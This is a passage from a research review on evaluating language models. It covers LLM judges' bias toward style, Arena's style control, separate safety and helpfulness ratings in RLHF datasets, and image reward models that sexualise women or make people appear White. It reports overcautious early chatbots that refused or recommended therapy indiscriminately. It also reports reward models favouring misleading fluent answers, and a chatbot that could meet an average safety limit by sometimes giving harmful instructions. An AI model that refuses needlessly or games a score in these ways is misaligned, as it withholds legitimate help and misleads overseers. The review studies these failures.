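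The unexplained variation could come from criteria that nobody asked for, or from chance. Some of DeepSeek's came from a software failure. In the two configurations without reasoning, the software couldn't extract about 13% to 17% of its verdicts and recorded them as ties. After the researchers converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to Elo scores, the criteria explained nearly all the variation. The researchers interpret this as evidence that Elo hides uncertainty. But Elo leaves one score per model, and five predictors can easily fit a dozen or so scores. Averaging over 500 questions also reduces random error, which is a good reason to average.

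### Answers with one thing changed

In the 2024 study, Feuer and colleagues also edited the answers of a small Llama 3 model that judges had ranked above a version of GPT-4. They told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers to be repetitive, terse or sarcastic without changing any facts. For a fourth version, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves. GPT-4o-mini then judged all four versions.

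| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One fact wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

Language-model judges penalized a sarcastic answer with the right facts far more than a polite one with an error. Most users would probably want the error penalized more, at least when it matters.

The changes weren't equally large, though. In the printed example, nearly every line of the sarcastic version mocks the user, while the wrong version changes only one sentence of a long answer, so that it recommends formatting data inconsistently "to facilitate easy querying". The judge may have missed the error, or noticed it and given it little weight, and the score doesn't show which. The shortened answer also lost some content: it no longer mentions Stanford CoreNLP, one of the software libraries the original suggested. A fairer comparison would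 vary the number of wrong facts to find how many lower the score as much as a rude tone does.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that machine-written answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating each quality separately made model judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. So the model judges could detect more errors than their overall ratings reflected, as GPT-4 could on LLMBar when it was instructed to put the user's request first.

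A judge with these priorities can reward training that barely improves instruction fidelity. Feuer and colleagues further trained three 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured instruction following with two benchmarks that have verifiable answers, and world knowledge with a larger set of benchmarks.

| Model before further training | Arena-Hard score | Instruction following | World knowledge |
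|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

The judge's score rose by at least half in every case. Instruction following moved by at most 2 points, well within its margin of error of about 3.5, and world knowledge fell slightly. Arena-Hard scores can therefore more than double without a detectable improvement in instruction following, and a developer who reported only the first column could claim a large gain in alignment. The table covers only small models and one set of preference data, so it doesn't show that preference training generally fails to improve instruction following.

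### Length and formatting in text arenas

Human voters reward style as well. Chen and colleagues, who built the test of edited scientific claims, trained a simple predictor on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. Reward models trained on such votes can also learn to score answers higher for style, including lists, bold text, links and emojis. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that adding biased data amounting to less than 1% of the training set is enough to create a significant bias.

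In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction known as style control. They wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude lower than many users expected. Their method adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and multiplying r by 400 converts it to rating points. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, list items, headers and bold passages. Each starts as a relative difference. For example, answers of 600 and 200 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by (600 − 200)/(600 + 200), or 0.5, as do answers of 60 and 20. The software then rescales these differences so that one unit is a standard deviation across all the comparisons. The regression estimates the models' ratings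 and the γ coefficients together, and the adjusted ratings predict which model would win if the two answers had the same style. The ranking changed when Li and colleagues applied this adjustment, and the adjusted version has been the arena's default since May 2025.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated the coefficients with new votes. In the experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model, and people at a language-modelling conference and online compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The agents then used the votes to train their chatbots further, and people compared the new versions.

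| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.394 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.222 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.117 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.007 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of the time under the 2024 coefficient, a 43-point rating advantage, and 60% of the time under the second-round coefficient, a 68-point advantage. Length had the largest effect in 2024, while lists and bold text seemed to matter more in the first round of 2026. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, and long answers tend to have more lists and bold text, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. The coefficients are better evidence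 that style matters overall than of how much each feature contributes.

The correction can erase most of a chatbot's lead. In the first round, NVIDIA's own chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 1182 points to 1161. After the correction, they were nearly level, at 1095 and 1094.

### When length is part of the answer

Style control assumes that style can be separated from substance, so that a long answer could be shortened without becoming less useful. That assumption is reasonable when the extra words are padding, but it fails when they provide something the user wanted.

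Suppose someone asks what to pack for a winter trip to Iceland. One answer lists 12 items and the other lists 25, including ice grips, which the first omits. Voters choose the second because of the ice grips, but the regression measures only the extra tokens and list items. If longer answers are often more thorough, the length coefficient includes some of the value of thoroughness, and adjusting for length removes that value from the scores of models that write thorough answers. Formatting can also be part of instruction fidelity. If a user asks for a bulleted list, an answer without one doesn't follow the instruction.

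One of the chatbots in RSI Arena gave very short answers in the first round, with a median of 61 tokens. After the agent saw the votes, the median rose to 508, and the chatbot's style-adjusted rating went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind. So the answers improved by more than the regression attributed to style. Much of that gain probably came from having room to explain things, and an adjustment that removed everything associated with length would have hidden that gain.

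Arenas can correct for loading time more safely than for length, because loading time affects votes but isn't part of the answer. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes an arena that also makes this adjustment. Correcting for tone is riskier, as it is for length. When Arena extended style control to the sentiment of answers, it acknowledged that the analysis was observational and that a positive tone might accompany real quality.

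Agreement with human votes doesn't show how much to correct a judge's scores for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts which answer a model judge would prefer if both were equally long, and this raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena's voters also reward length, so the improvement suggests only that the judge had favoured long answers more than they did. The corrected score may still be biased towards length. A correction can also go too far. In RewardBench, the right answer had to be no longer than the wrong one, and Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was then correct on 59.7% of pairs.

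Style also affects how sharply voters separate two models, which an added term can't capture. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that contests between closely related models were more one-sided than their ratings implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Similar wording and formatting predicted this effect better than similar meaning did. A plausible reason is that when two answers look alike, voters compare the details that differ. If so, differences in style can hide differences in substance as well as add to a score, though Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out that voters simply differ in what they care about.

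### Telling the judge to put accuracy first

Developers can also try to change a judge's priorities by changing its instructions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested this on 500 questions from a newer version of Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under two sets of instructions. The default instructions asked the judge to write its own answer first and to consider helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity as well as errors. The alternative put factual and technical accuracy above helpfulness but also dropped the step of writing an answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accuracy rule.

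Yorke converted the verdicts into a score from 0 to 100 for GPT-4.1 mini. With accuracy first, the score fell by 0.49 points, which isn't significantly different from zero. But the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 26.9% of the questions.

Most of those changes would have happened anyway. When Yorke reran the default instructions unchanged, 21.2% of outcomes changed, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The total hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

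| Judge's instructions | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change when the same setup runs again | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | | | 21.2% | |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only, no reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

Yorke measures the effect of the instructions by the excess, which is the disagreement between the two setups minus the average disagreement each shows with itself when rerun. For the accuracy rule, the excess is 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 9.1. The 26.9% alone would overstate the effect of the new instructions by a factor of about four.

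The excess is not the same as the share of questions affected, however. Let p be the chance of each outcome on a question under the default instructions, and q its chance under the new ones. If the runs are independent, the expected excess for that question is

½ × [(p_win − q_win)² + (p_tie − q_tie)² + (p_loss − q_loss)²]

If the chance of a win falls from 60% to 40% and the chance of a tie rises by the same amount, the excess is only 4 points. An average excess of 6.7 points could therefore mean that about one question in 15 switched completely, or that every question shifted by about 26 percentage points between two outcomes. Either way, the accuracy rule had a real effect that did not show in the total score.

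Nobody established which answers were right, so we can't tell whether the rule made the verdicts better. If the default judge had been rewarding style over accuracy, the rule might have corrected mistakes in both directions, but it might also have introduced as many as it removed. The two models' totals would look the same in both cases.

Other choices can matter more than the accuracy rule. In an earlier set of runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19 percentage points more than rerunning the default did. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested how ten judges rated the accuracy of answers to questions. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by up to 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge shifted it by up to 56.1 percentage points, but the judges'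 accuracy rarely changed much. So when a question has a clear right answer, a judge's design seems to affect its strictness more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Running a judge several times and combining the verdicts reduces random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average flip rate of 13.6% for single verdicts at temperature 1, but 28% of its questions were so unstable that they needed 15 or more runs. A more repeatable judge isn't always more useful, though. In Yorke's study, asking for the verdict without reasoning cut disagreement between reruns from 21.2% to 5.6%, but it also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, so part of the added consistency may have come from the judge declining to choose.

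### Verdicts that should change

Chen and colleagues say a valid judge needs both invariance, which means keeping its verdict after a harmless edit, and sensitivity, which means changing it after an edit that matters. Their judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity. Both averages come from tests of overclaiming in scientific statements, so the sensitivity figure doesn't estimate how often judges miss a broken instruction.

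The researchers had each judge grade how well a sentence kept to its evidence, then set the cut-off between verdicts themselves. A lower cut-off can raise a judge's sensitivity but reduce its steadiness, or invariance. To make the comparison fair, they compared sensitivity at settings where every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, and larger ones might do better.

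Sensitivity also depended on the kind of edit. Judges changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when a claim went from "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of the time when an edit removed a hedge such as "may". On average, they detected edits that broadened a claim (0.383) more often than edits that made it sound more certain (0.262), and this held for all seven judges. They may have missed added certainty more often because confident wording is a matter of style as well as meaning, but the experiment didn't test this.

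Chen and colleagues had also planned to include edits that made sentences longer without changing their claims, but had to drop them because the three human annotators couldn't agree on whether the claims stayed the same. Some of the first edits had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after the researchers filtered those out, one annotator thought that describing something more precisely usually changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The same annotators had agreed almost perfectly about changes to formatting, tone and word order, so style was fairly easy to separate from substance for those features, but not for added detail.

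## Safety ratings kept apart from preference ratings

When a user asks for something harmful, the response that follows the instruction most fully is also the most dangerous, so a rater who must pick one better response has to decide whether compliance or safety matters more. Several teams that built datasets for training chatbots avoided this problem by asking raters about safety separately.

### Three responses to a harmful request

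Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to pick the lock on a neighbour's shed without anyone noticing. One response gives full instructions, and another refuses in one line. A third leaves out the lock-picking, says that breaking in is a crime, and explains how to recover property that a neighbour won't return. The table lists invented scores from 0 to 1 for each response, then a weighted total. Any weight not given to safety goes to instruction fidelity.

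| Response | Fidelity | Safety | Total, safety weight 0.2 | Total, safety weight 0.6 | Total, safety weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Partial help | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Flat refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Full instructions rank first if safety has a weight below 0.4, partial help ranks first between 0.4 and 0.8, and the refusal ranks first above 0.8. Two raters who weight safety differently can therefore vote opposite ways on the same pair without either making a mistake.

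A weighted total can also rule out a compromise. If the partial help were clumsier, with 0.2 for fidelity and 0.7 for safety, it would never come first, because full instructions would beat it at any safety weight below 0.53 and the refusal would beat it at any weight above 0.4. By contrast, a rule that sets a minimum safety score of 0.6 and then picks the most faithful response would choose the partial help.

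Fidelity and safety don't conflict for most requests. If someone asks for a cake recipe, every plausible response is safe, so raters can choose between them on fidelity. The correlation between fidelity and safety therefore depends heavily on how many harmful requests are in the sample.

### Separate collections at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave raters two separate tasks. In both, crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.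 Workers mostly used their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", and agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

The two tasks produced separate conversations, so Bai and colleagues couldn't directly measure how helpfulness and harmlessness correlate. They tested the link by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so those trained only on helpfulness must have tended to favour responses that went along with harmful requests.

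Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in large models. The researchers also varied the weight λ in

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that large models may first identify the kind of request and then score the response accordingly. A model that identifies requests well can thus use a single score to reward both compliance with ordinary requests and refusal of harmful ones. But a developer who sees only that score can't tell which of the two has changed.

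Early chatbots trained on these scores were too cautious. Many gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Because red-teamers had picked the worse response, the data showed what to avoid but not what a good reply looked like. The researchers wanted a chatbot more like a "hostage negotiator", which explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. In the shed example, that would mean giving partial help, but their data rewarded flat refusal. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. Separate ratings evidently don't help much if the safety question is too crude to separate good refusals from lazy ones.

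### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, relied on a single overall ranking, but the priorities behind it changed between training and the final evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, then put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

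As an exception, the evaluation instructions allowed an output to win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not meant for a high-stakes field such as therapy or loan applications. ImageReward's instructions later included a similar exception.

OpenAI's researchers put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model to refuse raised hard design questions. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests. The researchers also dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful", because raters had to guess too much about how someone would use it. They asked instead about specific faults, such as sexual content, violent content or insults to a protected group. These faults were too rare in responses to customers' prompts to show significant differences between models.

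The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a single ranking doesn't always produce low agreement. They had passed a screening test and had a rule for resolving conflicts, which may explain why their agreement rate was higher than that of Anthropic's crowdworkers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because the crowdworkers' rate measured agreement with researchers, not with one another.

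### Two rankings of the same answers

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University went further in *BeaverTails* and had raters judge the same answers for both harmlessness and helpfulness. They took provocative questions, mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and had a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, answer each one several times. Raters first checked every answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked the answers to each question twice, by harmlessness and by helpfulness. The helpfulness ranking ignored harm, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine counted as helpful. The larger version of the dataset has 361,903 pairs of answers ranked both ways.

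Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tested whether separate questions made the raters' job easier. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chatbot on a reward model's scores.) They collected both separate judgements and a single overall preference for responses from the same round of their experiment. The last column below gives each agreement rate corrected for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, assuming two equally likely choices.

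| Dataset and question | Agreement between raters | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, safety | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Safe RLHF, one overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 60.91% | 0.22 |

Researchers also inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones. Raters therefore probably disagreed on the overall question partly because they weighed the two qualities differently.

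The gain is modest, though, and BeaverTails didn't reproduce it. Its raters agreed on the separate judgements about as often as Safe RLHF's raters agreed on overall preference. BeaverTails, whose method Safe RLHF followed, also had a rule that made agreement on safety easier. Raters could see which answers were labelled safe or harmful and had to rank every safe answer above every harmful one, so the rule determined the order of any pair with one of each. Helpfulness had no such rule, so the rise from 61.65% to 69.00% is better evidence that separation helps.

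Separate rankings also let researchers measure how helpfulness and safety are related. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on BeaverTails' helpfulness rankings and report that its scores were "not significantly correlated" with the safety labels. This is discriminant evidence that the two measure different qualities, since raters who marked harmful answers down on everything would have produced a clear correlation.

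The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models trained on helpfulness favoured harmful responses. One possible reason is that BeaverTails' comparison pools answers to different questions. If questions with mostly safe answers also had higher helpfulness scores, pooling could hide a trade-off between helpfulness and safety within each question. A better measure would be the share of pairs in which the more helpful answer was also the more harmful one.

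Another reason may be that many provocative questions have useful, safe answers. Asked how to "get rid of homeless people", Alpaca-7B wrote about affordable housing and mental health care. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's dataset, also ran a classifier over the harmless conversations in BeaverTails and found only 19% of them unhelpful. However, the audit reports a harmless share of 55%, while BeaverTails reports about 45%, so the 19% should be treated with some caution.

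### Training on two scores

Two sets of rankings produce two models. In Safe RLHF, a reward model R scores helpfulness and a cost model C scores harm. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, so that harmful answers tend to get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Training then looks for the chatbot that achieves

the highest average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d is a number the developer sets to make the limit stricter or looser. In practice the chatbot trains on R − λC. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below, so the penalty for harm grows only as long as the chatbot needs it.

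Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. GPT-4 judged weights of 1 and 2 to be better, but still worse than the adjustable weight. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the final chatbot scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness.

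Because the limit applies to the average, individual responses can fall below it. In the shed example, the clumsy partial help scores 0.2 for fidelity and 0.7 for safety. If the required average safety is 0.6, a chatbot could meet it exactly by giving full lock-picking instructions 40% of the time and refusing the rest of the time. Its average fidelity would be 0.4, twice what it would get by always giving partial help. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every response but moved to the average because the stricter version is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

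Training on separate judgements also seems to produce better chatbots than training on a single preference. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) collected both kinds of judgement on the same pairs of answers and trained three versions of Alpaca on each kind. The table shows how often each trained chatbot beat its untrained version, and includes BeaverTails' earlier comparison.

| Chatbot | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, separate |
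|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, BeaverTails | 65.1% | 85.6% | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgements did better every time, but the advantage in the later study was at most about six points. Even that may overstate their benefit, because the chatbots trained on them also used a different training method, with the adjustable penalty and a cost model trained on the safety labels. Training both groups with the same method would show how much the separate judgements contribute.

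PKU-SafeRLHF also added three levels of severity. A plain "unsafe" label does not distinguish an insult from human trafficking, but the levels depend on how many people a harm affects and whether they can recover without outside help.

Researchers have since kept the two scores but changed how training uses them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained chatbot stays within the limit, and replaces the average limit with one that should hold with high probability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the swings between the two goals that the adjustable weight can cause during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends separate ratings to models that take images as well as text.

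*MidPO* (2025) gives two examples of a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF failing in opposite ways. On a safe request, the chatbot was so cautious that it scored −4.25 on helpfulness, against 2.7 for MidPO's own method. On an unsafe request, it produced harmful content. Two chosen examples can't show how often either failure happens, but they show that the same chatbot can be too cautious on one request and not cautious enough on another, which an average safety score could hide.

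Evaluation has moved in the same direction. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), for instance, proposes evaluating reward models on several dimensions.

### Image scores and the people in the pictures

The most widely used image reward models produce one score, with no separate figure for safety. ImageReward's raters put harmlessness ahead of text match, but their rankings combined it with the other criteria. Abdel Magid and colleagues audited how PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor affect pictures of people. To see what each score rewards, they raised it using ReNO, the noise-adjusting method that Mannering and colleagues also used, for 100 steps on three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

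The first experiment used prompts for full-body photos of men and women, some specifying race and some adding an everyday activity such as eating a pizza or holding a book. None of the prompts asked for nudity. A classifier checked each image for "not safe for work" content before and after optimisation, and other software measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin.

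Optimising for PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. With PixArt-α, the share of flagged images rose by 25 points. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward also raised the flagged share more for women than for men, even though its raters had instructions about harmlessness.

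Abdel Magid and colleagues caution that ideas of what is "not safe for work" differ between cultures, and that a classifier may flag some people's bodies more readily than others'. This could exaggerate the gap between women and men. But the skin measurement, which doesn't depend on the classifier, shows a similar gap. The researchers are concerned that bare skin increased unequally, in images whose prompts didn't call for it, but they don't consider it a fault in itself.

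The second experiment tested whether optimisation changed people's apparent race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor working in a hospital. Then they optimised the image with the same prompt. Optimising with HPS made 89.2% of the people who hadn't appeared White appear White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who already appeared White nearly always still did afterwards. Optimising with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the apparent women into apparent men.

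When the researchers ran the optimisation backwards, lowering the score, Black, Latino and Asian people mostly kept their apparent race. This suggests that the search for noise hadn't simply produced unstable images that would revert to a generator's usual doctor after any change. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest, on average, among matched images that differed mainly in race or gender, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest".

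The method of classifying race is a more serious concern. Software compared each image's CLIP representation with those of photographs of people who had reported their own race. HPS is also built on CLIP, so optimising for it could shift the classification without changing the face enough for a person to notice. Optimising for ImageReward, which uses a different network, BLIP, still changed about three quarters of the images, so the shared use of CLIP can't account for the whole effect.

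Abdel Magid and colleagues list further limits. Race and gender are social categories that software can't read from a picture, so the results describe only how the people appeared to the software. The search for noise sometimes failed to produce the intended person. The team tested only one optimisation method and didn't fine-tune any generator. Fast generators like these also have their own biases. The percentages therefore measure what strong optimisation can do to an image, not how often users of a finished product would see such effects.

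### How a preference score can rise as safety falls

The sexualised images were improvements by PickScore's standard. Nobody asked the people whose choices trained it whether an image would be appropriate for someone who wanted a picture of a woman eating a pizza. A fidelity score can also miss changes of race, because a prompt for a doctor doesn't specify race and the optimised image can still match it perfectly.

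Even when raters care about safety, their votes may barely reflect it because few prompts test it. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for something harmful, and a new model wins 60% of the votes on the other 99%. If it won only 20% of the votes on the harmful prompts because raters disliked its unsafe answers, its overall share would still be 59.6%, about three Elo points lower than at 60%.

InstructGPT may show why safety ratings should be kept apart from preference ratings. Raters who were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time on customers' prompts. Yet in most cases it did what users asked, even when that could lead to harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Its skill at following instructions made it more likely both to be preferred and to produce harmful text when asked.

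In an arena, the voter may also be the person who made the harmful request. Someone who wants to pick a neighbour's lock will probably vote for the model that explains how, and the neighbour has no vote, so unsafe answers could raise a model's score. As a check, Anthropic's red-teamers deliberately tried to provoke harmful responses. They found this much easier with chatbots trained only on helpfulness data than with those also trained on harmlessness data.

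High average accuracy can hide failures of honesty in the same way. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless choices, Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 86%, compared with a human average of 75%. But it was confidently wrong on three items, each time scoring a sophisticated, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers was a fluent but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections.

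### Who sets the weights

One objection to separate scores is that they leave the hardest decision, how much helpfulness to trade for safety, to developers choosing a single version of a chatbot to release and customers choosing between chatbots. Raters who judge a whole response make that decision with the specific request in view. InstructGPT's exception for high-stakes fields suggests that the right balance depends on the task, which a fixed weight can't reflect. The people who combine the scores may also have no better claim to make the decision than the raters.

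Someone sets the weights between helpfulness and safety even when raters give only one overall judgement. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. They also reversed the order of priorities between training and evaluation, which a reader could not tell from the votes alone. With separate scores, a customer who disagrees with a developer's weights can apply different ones, and anyone can see whether a model gained helpfulness by giving up safety. The weights can even be chosen after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response.

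However, readers can see the weights only if developers publish them. In Safe RLHF, λ changes automatically during training, so a reader would need to know the limit d to judge how strict the developers were. The separate scores also contain some value judgements. BeaverTails ranks every harmless answer above every harmful one, so a useless refusal outranks an excellent answer with one minor risk, and no later choice of weights can undo that ranking.

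## Correlations among fifty-six language-model benchmarks

Reporting safety separately from preference helps only if the score labelled "safety" measures safety. Desai and colleagues tested how far readers can trust such labels by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings. None of the benchmarks records people's preferences, so the study can't show whether preference scores mix instruction fidelity with appeal. It does show how Campbell and Fiske's reasoning works on a large collection of real benchmarks.

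### An incomplete matrix

Campbell and Fiske's design requires measuring every construct by every method. Existing benchmarks don't cover every combination, because their creators worked separately and chose whatever method suited them. Psychologists also usually compare a new test with an established one, but hardly any AI benchmark has been validated enough to serve as a standard.

Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks, giving the same label to those whose creators described their purposes similarly. For example, they applied the label "safety detection" to both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset". Seventeen benchmarks fell under four capability labels: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 fell under seven safety labels: refusal, over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests), safety detection, ethics,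 privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. If the labels are right, benchmarks with the same label should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks with different labels do.

The researchers dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they didn't trust, leaving 48. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the ranking seemed to depend on answer format. On one of these, bAbI, the researchers had told models to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". Models that obeyed got those questions wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. The problem came to light because HELM, an earlier evaluation project, had ranked three of the same models differently.

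### One trait or two

A ranking uses only one total per model, so the researchers also analysed the answers to individual questions, on the 37 benchmarks where each answer is simply right or wrong. They assumed that

P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θₘ is the model's level on some trait and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the second competitor. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single θ per model covering both benchmarks, and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

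Suppose two benchmarks have equally hard questions. Model P gets 80% right on the first and 20% on the second, and model Q does the reverse. With a single trait, P and Q look equally able, every prediction is 50%, and the AUC is 0.5. With separate traits, the formula predicts 80% for P and 20% for Q on the first benchmark, and the AUC rises to 0.80. That gain of 0.30 would be strong evidence that the benchmarks measure different things. If P had got 80% on both and Q 20% on both, separate traits would not have raised the AUC. The actual gains were much smaller than 0.30, partly because differences in difficulty already make many answers predictable.

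### Labels that agree and labels that don't

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Assuming separate traits helps less when a reasoning benchmark is paired with a knowledge benchmark than when two reasoning benchmarks are paired. The rankings show a similar pattern, since benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly, on average, as benchmarks with the same label when summarisation was excluded. A developer who reports gains in both "reasoning" and "knowledge" may therefore be reporting the same gain twice.

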